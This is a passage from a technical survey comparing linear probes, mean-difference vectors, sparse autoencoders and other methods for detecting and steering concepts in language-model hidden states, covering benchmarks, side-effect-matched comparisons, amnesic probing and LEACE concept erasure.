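The benchmark compares the mean difference, which Wu and colleagues call DiffMean, and a linear probe with several other methods, including sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns, without labels, to break hidden states down into features. Its encoder computes a score for each of thousands of features and sets low scores to zero. Its decoder has one vector per feature and rebuilds the hidden state by adding up these vectors, each multiplied by its feature's score. Training reduces the reconstruction error while penalising the number of non-zero scores, so that only a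 few features are active at each token. Each feature has an encoder vector for detecting it and a decoder vector for steering. Wu and colleagues used autoencoders that Google had already trained, and took their 500 concepts per site from labels that language models had written for the features.

AxBench introduces ReFT-r1 (rank-1 representation finetuning), which learns one vector *w* for both detecting a concept and steering towards it. During training, it scores each token by the dot product of its hidden state with *w* and sets negative scores to zero. It then averages the highest scores in the text, multiplies *w* by this average and adds the result to the hidden states. Training adjusts *w* to make the model more likely to write the positive examples, while a penalty pushes the remaining token scores towards zero. The vector therefore has to influence what the model writes, and how strongly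 it does so during training depends on how well it picks out relevant tokens. The mean difference and the probe are both computed without using the model's output.

These are the averages over the four sites:

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen by AUROC | 0.917 | 0.157 |
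| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen by label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| First principal component | 0.652 | 0.105 |

In the prompting row, a language model detects the concept by rating each text, and steering means adding a written instruction to include the concept.

The first three methods are statistically tied on detection. But this test does not require much understanding of the concepts, because a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914.

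On steering, the mean difference scored more than twice as high as the probe, but both scored low. Any response that scores above zero gets between 1 and 2, so the mean difference's average of 0.239 means that only 12–24% of its responses scored above zero. For the probe, the figure is 5–10%. The mean difference scored higher at the earlier layer of each model (0.297 and 0.322) than at the later layer (0.178 and 0.158). The probe scored about 0.1 at all four sites.

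The poor results for principal components are unsurprising because Wu and colleagues computed the first component from the positive examples alone. That component shows how texts with the concept differ from one another, which may have little to do with the concept.

The two autoencoder rows show that better detection does not always mean better steering. Choosing each feature by its AUROC on the training data, instead of by its label, raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered the steering score.

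### The case for sparse autoencoders

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that AxBench underrated sparse autoencoders because it relied on poor feature labels. They mainly change how features are matched with concepts. AxBench starts from a feature's existing label and tests whether the feature can produce it. Jørgensen and Hansen instead start from posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag posts with topics such as "baseball". They look for features active in posts with a given tag and inactive in others, discard those with little effect on the model's output, and keep the 50 best matches for each site.

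They tested the matches on two layers of Gemma-2-9B. Steering with tags from several of the sites did not work as well as prompting, but it came close to the score of about 0.6 that AxBench reported on this model for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small additions to a model's weight matrices.

The improvement seems to come from the choice of features and labels. When Jørgensen and Hansen steered with 100 random features and their original labels, they got results broadly in line with AxBench's. They describe tuning the steering strength for each feature as a departure from AxBench, but Wu and colleagues had already tuned it for each concept.

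Keeping only the best matches makes the task easier because it leaves out concepts for which the autoencoder has no good feature. The new labels may also be easier to steer towards with any method, since prompting scored higher on them too. Jørgensen and Hansen did not test the mean difference or the probe on the new concepts, so their results show that some autoencoder features steer well, but not that these features steer better than a mean difference for the same concept.

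Other researchers also found that the choice of feature matters. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured how well each feature matches the model's input and how strongly it affects the output. Most features did well on only one of the two. With features selected by their effect on the output, autoencoders at layer 31 outperformed all other AxBench methods that change hidden states. At layer 20, they reached 90.7% of the best such method's score. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) obtained further gains in three models by selecting features according to how much they change the model's confidence in its next token. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that choosing the features with the strongest statistical link to a behaviour is not the best way to steer.

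### Results with matched examples

AxBench's positive and negative examples differ in more than the concept. GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive ones and Gemma wrote the negative ones, in response to different instructions. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) removed these other differences in *Does Steering Break Your Model?* by having one model, DeepSeek-V3.2, write 72 pairs of responses for each AxBench concept. Both responses in a pair answer the same instruction, but only one expresses the concept.

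The mean difference still had only a modest effect. In Gemma-2-2B, it raised the concept rating by 0.31 on the 0–2 scale, compared with 0.68 for ReFT-r1 and 0.96 for prompting. It also lowered the relevance and fluency ratings by about 0.26 each. Yang and colleagues also tested the linear probe but left it out of this comparison, which includes only methods that raised the overall score by at least 0.1. The probe therefore still did worse than the mean difference, even with matched examples.

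Newer methods that learn from the model's output do much better. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) trained a vector for every layer, with a strength that varies from token to token. Their method beat prompting on AxBench at layer 20 of both Gemma models. Yang and colleagues tested this method too, and their tests also covered mathematics, general knowledge and safety. In those tests, no method that changes hidden states expressed the concept more strongly than prompting without also causing larger side effects.

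### Why the rankings shift between studies

The choice of negative examples matters because both vectors can pick up differences in topic or author that accompany the concept. For a maths concept in AxBench, the positive examples are about maths but 70% of the negative examples are ordinary text, so both vectors can represent maths in general as well as the concept. Im and Li's pairs differed only in the answer letter, so neither vector could pick up a difference in topic.

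The way token scores are pooled can change which of two texts ranks higher. Suppose one text mentions the concept once in 100 tokens, scoring 5 at that token and 0 elsewhere, while another never mentions it but scores 0.2 throughout. The first text ranks higher by maximum score, 5 to 0.2, but the second ranks higher by mean score, 0.2 to 0.05. Occasional high scores on irrelevant tokens will therefore hurt a method more under the maximum, and a small constant error will hurt it more under the mean.

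The choice of tokens also matters during training. AxBench labels every token in a positive example as positive when training its probe, including words like "the" that have nothing to do with the concept. Marks and Tegmark used one hidden state per statement, taken at the final punctuation mark, when the model had processed the whole statement.

The mean difference has an advantage when there are few examples, because a probe also depends on the covariance, which is hard to estimate from a small sample. Yang and colleagues found that the mean difference kept a relatively large share of its steering effect when they reduced the training set to a few examples, while ReFT-r1 needed more data to approach its full effect. A study with very little data may therefore understate what learned methods can do.

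The probe a study tests depends on how it is regularised. A stronger ridge penalty moves the probe towards the mean difference, and stopping training early can have a similar effect. Wu and colleagues chose their probe's training settings, including weight decay (which keeps the weights small), by how well the probe detected ten of the concepts. Those settings may not be the best for steering. In the earlier truth example, a researcher who tuned λ for detection would choose 0, although a moderate λ detects truth almost as well and changes formality much less.

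Tuning can matter as much as the choice of method. In AxBench, LoRA scored about 0.64 on Gemma-2-2B. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports 0.914 for LoRA on the same model and benchmark, after choosing the learning rate by steering score. The two set-ups may differ in other ways, but the gap between these LoRA scores is larger than the gap between the mean difference and the probe in AxBench.

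The studies also set the length of the steering vector in different ways:

| Study | Length of the steering vector |
|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | One standard deviation along the direction, times a tuned strength |
| Marks and Tegmark | Enough to match the probe's output for the average true statement |
| Im and Li | Natural length for the mean difference, one standard deviation for the probe, times a tuned or fixed multiplier |
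| Wu and colleagues | The highest score in the test texts, times the best of 14 factors for each concept |
| Yang and colleagues | One factor per method, the same for all concepts |

Steering vectors whose length is set by the spread of the scores tend to be shorter for the probe, because hidden states have less variation unrelated to the concept along the probe's direction. In the truth example, the standard deviation over all statements is 2 along the mean difference and 1.36 along the probe, so adding one standard deviation would move a hidden state about a third less with the probe. Tuning the strength corrects this only if the range of strengths tried is wide enough.

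Even when both vectors have the same length, one can disturb the model more than the other. A fairer test compares them at strengths that change the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* ran this test and found that the best direction for detection was still not the best one for steering.

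## Is the best detector still a weaker steering vector when side effects are held equal?

In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker measured how well the best detectors steer when side effects are held equal. For truthfulness, a direction near the best detector had only 21–64% of the effect that the mean difference had on the model's answers. For sentiment, the gap depended on which texts they used to compute the vectors.

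### Measuring the side effect

The researcher runs the model on neutral sentences with and without the vector and compares the two sets of next-token probabilities. The usual measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = sum over all tokens of *p* ln(*p*/*q*)

Here *p* is a token's probability without the vector and *q* is its probability with it. The divergence is measured in nats and is 0 if the probabilities don't change. If a model gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each and steering changes these to 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is 0.020 nats.

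Sadeghi and Becker averaged the divergence over 200 sentences from Wikipedia and called this average *K*. They added each direction at six strengths, where strength is the length of the added vector divided by the length of the hidden state it changes. They set the budget for all directions to the *K* that the mean difference produced at a strength of 0.1. In Gemma they used 0.01, because 0.1 already had about 100 times the side effect. The budgets were 0.0013–0.0028 nats, roughly the size of a change in probabilities from 50:50 to 53:47.

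Few directions matched the budget exactly at any of the six strengths, so the researchers estimated the effect at the budget by interpolating linearly between the two nearest strengths. They interpolated against √*K* because, for a small push, doubling the strength quadruples *K*, so √*K* grows in proportion to the strength.

### Why equal length is not enough

Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, explain why they match KL divergence instead of vector length. Suppose a researcher adds a direction *v* with length *c*, and wants to raise some score of the model's behaviour. For small interventions,

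*K* ≈ ½ *c*² × *v*·(*Fv*)

change in score ≈ *c* × *v*·*g*

The matrix *F*, called the Fisher information, records how sensitive the model's predictions on neutral text are to a shift in each direction. The vector *g* is the gradient of the score, which points in the direction that raises it fastest per unit of length. Solving the first line for *c* and substituting it into the second gives the effect at a fixed budget:

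change in score ≈ √(2*K*) × *v*·*g* / √(*v*·(*Fv*))

For example, let *F* = [[4, 0], [0, 1]] and *g* = (3, 2). A step of length 1 along the first coordinate raises the score by 3 and has a *K* of 2, while a step of length 1 along the second raises the score by 2 and has a *K* of 0.5. To reduce its *K* to 0.5, the first step must shrink to half its length, and it then raises the score by only 1.5, less than the second step's 2.

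The best steering direction for a fixed size of side effect is *F*⁻¹*g*, which raises the score by 2.5 in the example. It has the same form as the Fisher discriminant, *S*⁻¹*D*, because it maximises the rise in the score relative to the change in the model's predictions, just as the discriminant maximises the difference between the group means relative to the spread of hidden states within each group. If *g* pointed along the mean difference *D* and *F* were proportional to *S*, the best detector would also be the best steering vector. Neither condition has to hold, since *S* comes from the texts alone and *F* also depends on what later layers do with the hidden states.

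A probe can still be useful for steering if the researcher does not add its weights directly. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026) describes dual steering. Of all the changes that would give a linear probe the desired output, this method uses the one that best preserves the model's predictions about everything except the target concept.

### How much does any disturbance do?

Matching *K* makes two vectors comparable, but part of each one's effect might still come from disturbing the model, whatever the direction. To measure that part, Luo and colleagues generated 320 random directions for Qwen3-14B and scaled each to the same *K* as a mean difference meant to make the model less likely to agree with users' false claims. The random directions were almost at right angles to the mean difference, yet they had 26.5% of its effect on average. If the model responded in proportion to each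 push, their effects would average close to zero, because random directions are as likely to point one way as the other. The disturbance itself must therefore have shifted the score.

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, ran a similar check on seven behaviours in four models with 7–8 billion parameters. The mean difference moved the probability of the target answer by an average of 12.4 percentage points in the intended direction, while random directions with a similar *K* had almost no effect. The contribution of disturbance thus varies, and researchers have to measure it in each case.

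### Detection and steering along the same family

Sadeghi and Becker measured detection and steering along the family (*S* + λ*I*)⁻¹*D*, which runs from the probe at small λ to the mean difference at large λ. They tested the mean difference itself and 13 values of λ from 0.001τ to 1,000τ, each about 3.2 times the last. Here τ is the average within-class variance per dimension, so at λ = τ the added term λ*I* has the same total variance as *S*.

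The experiment used Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B, at a layer about 44% of the way through each model. The truthfulness test used TruthfulQA questions with true and false answers. Half of the questions were used to compute the directions, and the other half to test them. AUROC measured detection, and the change in a margin measured steering. The margin is the log-probability of the true answer minus that of the most likely false one.

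The sentiment test used 2,000 Yelp reviews, half positive and half negative. The probe read the first 120 words of a review. The steering prompt was the first 24 words of a review followed by "Overall, the experience was". The steering effect was measured as the change in the log-odds of eight positive words, such as "great", against eight negative ones.

| Concept | Model | Best AUROC | Best λ for detection | Best λ for steering |
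|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama | 0.960 | τ–3τ | 316τ |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | 0.961 | τ | 100τ–316τ |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 0.968 | 0.3τ–τ | 32τ |
| Sentiment | Llama | 0.981 | 3τ | 32τ |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 0.966 | 3τ | 32τ |
| Sentiment | Gemma | 0.978 | τ | 10τ–32τ |

Directions within a range were not distinguishable from the best one with the available data. In all six cases, the best direction for steering was closer to the mean difference than the best direction for detection. Detection got worse as the direction approached the mean difference, where the AUROC was only 0.60–0.89.

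Gemma is the extreme case. The mean difference had an AUROC of 0.60 for truthfulness and 0.63 for sentiment, not much better than guessing. Adding it still raised the truthfulness margin by 0.56 nats, which makes the true answer about 1.75 times as likely relative to the best false one. Discarding vectors that detect poorly would therefore have excluded one that steers the model.

The best settings for detection and steering are far apart, but a setting between them can work nearly as well for both. For truthfulness in Llama, the AUROC at 10τ was 0.0065 below its best value, and the direction had 74% of the mean difference's steering effect, compared with 21% at τ.

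### Sentiment and the choice of texts

For sentiment, the best detector steered about as well as the mean difference, with 99–111% of its effect. A direction between the two steered better than either. Sadeghi and Becker picked the best λ on one half of the test data and measured its effect on the other half, to avoid counting gains that were due to chance. That effect was 27–56% larger than the mean difference's. For truthfulness, the same procedure produced a gain of at most 10%, which did not meet the standard they had set in advance.

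This contrast between the concepts may be due to the texts. In the main experiment, the researchers computed the sentiment directions from long passages but added them after much shorter prompts with a different ending. They therefore ran a second experiment in which the probe read the same kind of text that they steered. The figures below are percentages of the mean difference's effect:

| Concept | Model | At τ, original texts | At τ, matched texts | Chosen λ, original texts | Chosen λ, matched texts |
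|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama | 21 | 29 | 101 | 104 |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | 25 | 19 | 110 | 108 |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 64 | 130 | 107 | 187 |
| Sentiment | Llama | 76 | 22 | 131 | 103 |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 79 | 34 | 156 | 131 |
| Sentiment | Gemma | 100 | 54 | 127 | 99 |

With matched texts, the results for sentiment look much more like those for truthfulness. The direction at τ steers much worse than the mean difference, and the advantage of an intermediate direction disappears in Llama and Gemma and shrinks in Qwen. In all six cases, the best steering direction is still closer to the mean difference than the best detector is.

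For truthfulness in Gemma, by contrast, the direction at τ now steered better than the mean difference. The matched version left out an instruction to answer literally and carefully, and without it the mean difference's effect fell from 0.56 to 0.19 nats. The high percentages therefore mostly reflect a weaker mean difference.

The second experiment doesn't isolate the cause because it changed more than one thing at a time. Matching the texts also meant computing the sentiment directions from only 24 words of each review and, for truthfulness, replacing the space between question and answer with a line break.

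Sadeghi and Becker tested a third concept, "unknown", on 4,000 factual questions that the models could decline to answer. They labelled a question as unknown if none of a model's six attempts was correct. They called a wrong answer an uncertain error if the model repeated it in at most two of five further attempts. Steering towards "unknown" with the mean difference turned 44% of uncertain errors into "I don't know" in Llama, 30% in Qwen and 18% in Gemma. With the same side effect, the best detector converted 32%, 28% and 18%, so it was clearly weaker only in Llama. Random directions converted 1–9%. The mean difference converted only 2–5% of confident errors, which the model repeated at least four times.

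### Predicting the steering effect from cosines

A simple assumption explains much of the pattern. Suppose that only the part of a push that lies along the mean difference changes the behaviour. Then

effect relative to the mean difference ≈ (relative strength allowed by the budget) × (cosine with the mean difference)

The budget allowed directions at the probe end to be 1.3–1.5 times as strong as the mean difference. The lowest cosine with the mean difference measured there was 0.25, so a direction with that cosine and 1.5 times the strength should have about 38% of the mean difference's effect (0.25 × 1.5). The only steering measurement this prediction uses is the effect of the mean difference.

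The formula also explains how an intermediate direction can beat the mean difference even if only the component along the mean difference steers. A direction 10 degrees from the mean difference has a cosine of 0.985 with it. If the tilt reduces *K* by 5% at a given strength, the researcher can increase the strength by 2.6% for the same *K*, and the effect is about 1% larger than with the mean difference. Tilting further eventually loses more from the lower cosine than it gains from the added strength.

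The predicted and measured curves had correlations of 0.91–1.00 across the 14 directions. For truthfulness in Qwen, the values also agreed well. The predicted and measured effects were 33% and 25% of the mean difference's effect at τ, 79% and 80% at 10τ, and 111% and 112% at 100τ.

The prediction fails in two places. For sentiment in Llama and Qwen, intermediate directions steered better than predicted. At 100τ in Qwen, the predicted effect was 119% and the measured effect was 151%, so some of the push perpendicular to the mean difference must also have changed sentiment. In Gemma, the prediction was too low throughout. At 10τ, the predicted effect on truthfulness was 53% and the measured effect was 107%. Sadeghi and Becker attribute this to a large component of Gemma's mean difference that contributes to neither detection nor steering. A direction without this component has a low cosine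 with the mean difference but steers just as well.

Luo and colleagues found that the steering effect depended much less on the cosine. They pooled their random directions with 640 others that were more closely aligned with the mean difference, all at the same *K*. Directions with a cosine of about 0.30 had 73% of the mean difference's effect, and those with a cosine of 0.49 had 85%. Part of that effect comes from disturbance, since directions at a right angle to the mean difference already had over a quarter of its effect. Their budget of about 0.1 nats was also much larger than Sadeghi and Becker's, and the approximation holds only for small pushes. The results cover one behaviour at one layer of one model, but they show that a low cosine with the mean difference is not enough to predict that a vector will steer badly.

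### Other layers and budgets

The main experiment used one layer per model. Sadeghi and Becker repeated it at ten depths, which gave 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, and tested a coarser set of six directions in each. In 59 combinations, the best steering directions lay closer to the mean difference than the best detectors did, though the two ranges overlapped in four of these. The exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of Llama, where the mean difference did not steer at all.

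This result is about where the two peaks lie, and the mean difference does not always steer better than the probe. For truthfulness, the best detector had 16–70% of the mean difference's effect at the layers of Llama and Qwen where steering worked. For sentiment, it had 71–172%, depending on the layer and model. The layer experiment used the original texts, so it probably overstates how well the sentiment detectors steer.

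Depth affected steering much more than detection. In Llama, the best AUROC for truthfulness was 0.946 at layer 10 and 0.937 at layer 28. Over the same range, the effect of steering with the mean difference fell from 0.455 to 0.011 nats, even though the budget at layer 28 was nearly five times the budget at layer 14. A concept can therefore be easy to read from a late layer even when adding this vector there barely changes the answer.

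The size of the budget made little difference. The best steering direction stayed at 3τ or beyond in all six main cases as the budget varied from a quarter to four times the original.

### What the budget leaves out

*K* measures how much one next-token prediction changes after each neutral sentence. It does not measure disruption on the task prompts or over a long generated answer, as Sadeghi and Becker acknowledge. Two vectors with the same *K* could disrupt the model by different amounts in those cases.

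Raj's experiments show that steering can reduce accuracy on one task even when losses on others are limited. For each mean difference, Raj chose the strength with the largest effect that kept estimated losses on three standard benchmarks within a limit. With a limit of three percentage points, 40 of 55 vectors kept both their effect and the models' accuracy on new questions from the same benchmarks. But accuracy on school mathematics problems, which the limit did not cover, fell by an average of 10 points. That average is uncertain because the test had only 64 problems and the drop was statistically clear in 14 of 56 cases. Yang and colleagues found that the ranking of steering methods changes with the side effect measured.

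Sadeghi and Becker state several other limits. They tested three concepts in three models, and only single directions from one family. These directions come from a formula, so a probe trained by logistic regression on the same texts could point in a different direction. They computed and tested the truthfulness directions on the same data set, TruthfulQA, so these vectors may work less well on other questions. They also measured changes in probability rather than accuracy, and a vector can raise the true answer's margin without making it the model's first choice.

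### The theoretical case for the mean difference

Im and Li prove that adding the average difference between paired hidden states brings the states of texts without a concept closer to those of their matching texts with it, in average squared distance, than adding any other vector. The theorem assumes that every text without the concept has a matching text with it, that the averages are finite, and that the researcher adds the same vector to the hidden state of every text without the concept.

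The proof is short. Let *d* be the difference between the hidden states in a pair, and let *D* be its average over all pairs. Then

average of ‖*d* − *v*‖² = average of ‖*d* − *D*‖² + ‖*D* − *v*‖²

The first term on the right does not depend on *v*, and the second is zero when *v* = *D*. The same argument proves the theorem when the distance weights some directions more than others.

The answer depends on the goal. If the goal is to match the partner's hidden state, steering also reproduces any confounds, and its side effects are not limited. Under a limit on *K*, the best small step is *F*⁻¹*g*, which may differ from *D*.

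Im and Li's second argument against probes concerns vector length. In an idealised data set where every pair differs by the same vector, the mean difference recovers that vector exactly, whereas a classifier may find roughly the right direction but the wrong length. This matters when researchers use a vector at its natural length, but not when they adjust the strength of every vector to the same *K*. That leaves the argument about direction, but the sentiment results with the original texts show that the theorem's best direction does not always have the largest effect on the output.

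### A good separator that barely steers

Developers give a chatbot its general instructions in a system prompt, and these can conflict with what a user asks for. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) studied 41 such conflicts. Llama 3.1 8B followed the system prompt in only 10% of trials. The researchers used the model's hidden states at the end of the prompt to predict which instruction it would follow.

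They computed a mean difference, a logistic regression probe and an "IID mass-mean" direction, which is the Fisher discriminant with 0.000001 added to each variance. The Fisher discriminant predicted the winner with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for the two outcomes) of 0.97 at its best layer, against 0.92 for logistic regression and 0.81 for the mean difference. A classifier whose only inputs were the conflict, the wording of the instructions and which side had which instruction reached 0.80, so the mean difference added almost nothing to that information. The average absolute cosine between the mean difference and the Fisher discriminant was 0.02.

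For steering, the researchers chose four conflicts, such as whether to answer in JSON (a data format) or plain text. Strong steering often made the model repeat itself endlessly, and a broken response can pass an automatic check by accident. They therefore counted only responses that passed a quality filter:

| Vector added at layer 12 | Share following the system prompt |
|---|---|
| None | 0.132 |
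| Fisher discriminant ("IID mass-mean") | 0.156 |
| Probe for a single conflict, strength 5 | 0.11–0.26 |
| Average of the four probes, strength 5 | 0.395 |
| Average of the four probes, strength 7 | 0.530 |

The Fisher discriminant separated the two outcomes best on these four conflicts, but hardly changed which instruction the model followed. This is unsurprising given Sadeghi and Becker's results for truthfulness, where directions computed with a constant below 0.1τ had almost no steering effect. If τ is about 0.01 here, as it was in the same model at a nearby layer, the constant of 0.000001 is about 0.0001τ, which is below the range they tested.

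The average of four probes shows that probe weights can make a useful steering vector. Each probe's direction presumably depends partly on details of the conflict it was trained on, and averaging would reduce the effect of those details while keeping what the four have in common. A single probe trained on all the conflicts together steered less well, which Balp-Straffon and colleagues explain by saying that the conflicts with the largest shifts in the hidden states dominated it.

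The study doesn't show whether the mean difference would have done even better, because the researchers did not steer with it. They also did not match side effects, and instead used a quality filter, which is a much looser control than a fixed *K*. Even with the filter, some successes were doubtful. In one case, the system prompt asked for the present tense and the user asked for the past. The steered response switched to the future tense, and the automatic check counted this as following the system prompt.

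### Changing the angle and changing the length

Adding a vector to a hidden state changes both its direction and its length. In the toy data for fear, adding the mean difference (3, −1) to the calm text at (1, 2) gives (4, 1). The cosine with the mean difference rises from 0.14 to 0.84, and the length rises from 2.2 to 4.1. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, separated these two changes in seven models with 1–70 billion parameters, using data sets on truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity.

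They first tested whether the information about each concept is in a hidden state's length or its angle. Linear probes worked almost equally well on the original hidden states and on hidden states rescaled to length 1, while probes given only the length were close to guessing. For these concepts, the information is therefore almost entirely in the angle.

This seems to favour steering by rotation, which turns the hidden state towards the concept without changing its length. But strong rotation damaged the models' general abilities. Aparin and Gaintseva rotated hidden states until their cosine with the mean difference was 0.7, then lengthened them by 20% at the same angle. This reduced perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, by a factor of about 1.8. Across the lengths they tried, the results on the concepts differed by no more than about 2.5 percentage points.

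This may be because rotating a hidden state toward the concept at a fixed length shrinks its other components. A hidden state of length *r* with a cosine of 0.7 to the concept has a component of length 0.7*r* along the concept and one of 0.71*r* at a right angle to it. If it started almost at a right angle to the concept, rotation has shrunk everything else in the hidden state by 29%. Making the result 20% longer reduces that loss to 14%. Plain addition leaves the other components unchanged and increases the total length to 1.4*r*. Aparin and Gaintseva similarly hypothesize that a fixed length leaves less room for other information.

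They used only mean differences, so their study doesn't compare these with probes. Sadeghi and Becker compared the two using a form of rotation. In the four of six cases where rotation could reach the budget, the best direction for steering was again closer to the mean difference than the best direction for detection. The best steering directions were now between 3τ and 32τ, and for truthfulness an intermediate direction beat the mean difference by 73% in Llama and 40% in Qwen. Those gains are hard to interpret because the method rotated each hidden state by an amount that depended on its current angle. Near τ and 10τ, it acted more strongly on the test questions than on the neutral sentences used to measure *K*, so steering with intermediate directions was stronger than the budget was meant to allow.

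## Does any of these vectors show that the model uses the concept?

Steering shows that a vector can change what a model writes, but the model might still never use the concept when it processes ordinary text. "The model uses this concept" combines several claims, and each needs its own test:

| Claim | Test |
|---|---|
| Readability: the hidden states contain the concept in a form that a probe can detect | Train a probe and measure its accuracy on new texts |
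| Sufficiency: adding the vector changes the output | Steer the model and compare the outputs |
| Necessity: the model needs the concept to produce its usual output | Erase the concept from the hidden states and measure what changes |
| Natural prediction: ordinary differences in the concept's score go with differences in behaviour | Leave the model alone and correlate the scores with its behaviour |

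None of these claims implies another. Suppose a model's hidden states encode how formal a sentence is, but later layers don't use that information. A probe can then read formality, although erasing it doesn't change the output. If the model stores the same information twice, erasing one copy may have no effect even though the model uses the information. A score may predict behaviour merely because the topic of the text influences both. And adding a vector can change the output through a mechanism that ordinary text never activates.

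### When the probe learns the task

High accuracy may reflect what the probe learned in training more than what the hidden states represent. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this with ELMo, a language model from 2018. Their probes predicted each word's part of speech from 45 possible tags. For comparison, they invented a control task in which every word in the vocabulary gets a random tag and keeps it wherever it appears. "Cat" might always have tag 7 and "ran" tag 31. ELMo has no reason to represent these tags, so a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity:

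| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Network with one hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network is no better at grammar than the linear probe, but it memorises far more, so we can learn little about ELMo from its 97.3% accuracy. The linear probe also memorises a lot, which can mislead researchers who compare layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Accuracy may be higher on the first layer only because words are easier to recognise there.

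*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need a baseline but criticises the control task. A real word's part of speech can change with context, but the control task gives each word a single tag, so the ideal solution is pure memorisation. Low accuracy on the control task therefore shows that a probe memorises badly, which doesn't necessarily mean that it detects grammar.

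Concept probes have a similar problem, because a fear probe can rely on words like "trembling" that appear in frightening stories. Even a probe that avoids such shortcuts shows only that the concept can be read from the hidden states, not that the model uses it.

### Readable information that the model does not need

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT, a Google model that predicts missing words, needs information about a grammatical property to make its predictions. They trained linear classifiers to detect the property in the hidden states that feed BERT's word prediction, then removed the directions those classifiers used. They repeated this with new classifiers until the classifiers did barely better than always guessing the most common label. They then measured how well BERT still predicted words. As a control, they removed the same number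 of random directions.

BERT's accuracy was about 94% before any removal:

| Property | Probe accuracy | Always guessing the most common label | Word prediction, property removed | Word prediction, random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 94.3% | 93.9% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
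| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5% | 13.2% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Grammatical relations | 76.0% | 11.4% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

Probes detected phrase boundaries well, yet removing the information about them didn't lower BERT's accuracy. Removing information about the 12 part-of-speech tags lowered accuracy by 32 percentage points, compared with 4 for removing random directions, so BERT probably needs that information for this task. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removal (0.085), though six properties are too few to establish much.

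The experiment in the last row lacks a usable control. The procedure removed up to 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions to erase grammatical relations. Removing as many random directions did almost as much damage, so we can learn little from the result about grammatical relations in particular.

In these tests, BERT's input included the word it had to predict. With the word hidden, BERT's accuracy was 57.7%. Removing information about where phrases start lowered it to 56.9%, and removing information about where they end lowered it to 56.2%, slightly more than removing random directions did. BERT may therefore use phrase boundaries a little when it predicts a word from context.

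The result also depends on how researchers remove the property. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compared the original procedure with two more precise ones. With the original procedure, removing random directions did more damage than removing the property in two of three cases. This never happened with mean projection, which removes the differences between the group means, or with LEACE, a related method.

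In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) traced which features in Gemma 2 2B contributed to a toxicity probe's score on each prompt and which contributed to the next token. They obtained these features by replacing the model's feed-forward networks with a transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but learns to reproduce what each feed-forward network computes.

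Removing the features that contributed only to the probe cut the probe's average score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the most likely next token. Removing the features that contributed only to the token changed the token every time but barely changed the probe's score. The separation was weaker for truthfulness, where removing the probe's features changed the token in 25% of cases.

This result follows partly from the setup, because Palit and colleagues chose the probe's features for having no traced influence on the next token. Those features might also affect later tokens. Still, the experiment shows how a model can represent a toxic quotation in a harassment report and continue with a harmless word such as "removed". A probe would detect the toxicity, but its score would be little help in predicting what the model writes next.

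### Erasing a concept with LEACE

No linear probe can beat a constant guess when a concept's two groups have the same average hidden state. *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) turns this theorem into a method for erasing concepts. The method makes the group averages equal using the linear change that moves the hidden states least, in average squared distance.

It does this in three steps. It whitens the hidden states so that they vary equally in every direction, removes the direction that separates the groups, and then reverses the whitening. For a concept with two labels, the whole operation reduces to

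new *h* = *h* − *D* × (*w*·(*h* − *m*)) / (*w*·*D*)

where *D* is the mean difference, *w* is the Fisher discriminant and *m* is the average of all the hidden states. LEACE therefore needs both vectors. The probe direction measures how much of the concept a hidden state contains, and the mean difference is the direction along which LEACE removes it.

In the earlier truth example, *D* was (2, 0), *w* was (1.2, −0.8) and *m* was (0, 0). The informal true statement was at (−0.41, −1.41). Its dot product with *w* is 0.63, and dividing by *w*·*D* = 2.4 gives 0.26. LEACE subtracts 0.26 × (2, 0), which moves the statement to (−0.94, −1.41). For every statement, this replaces the first number with two-thirds of the second, which is the best estimate of the first number for someone who doesn't know whether the statement is true. The averages for true and false statements both become (0, 0).

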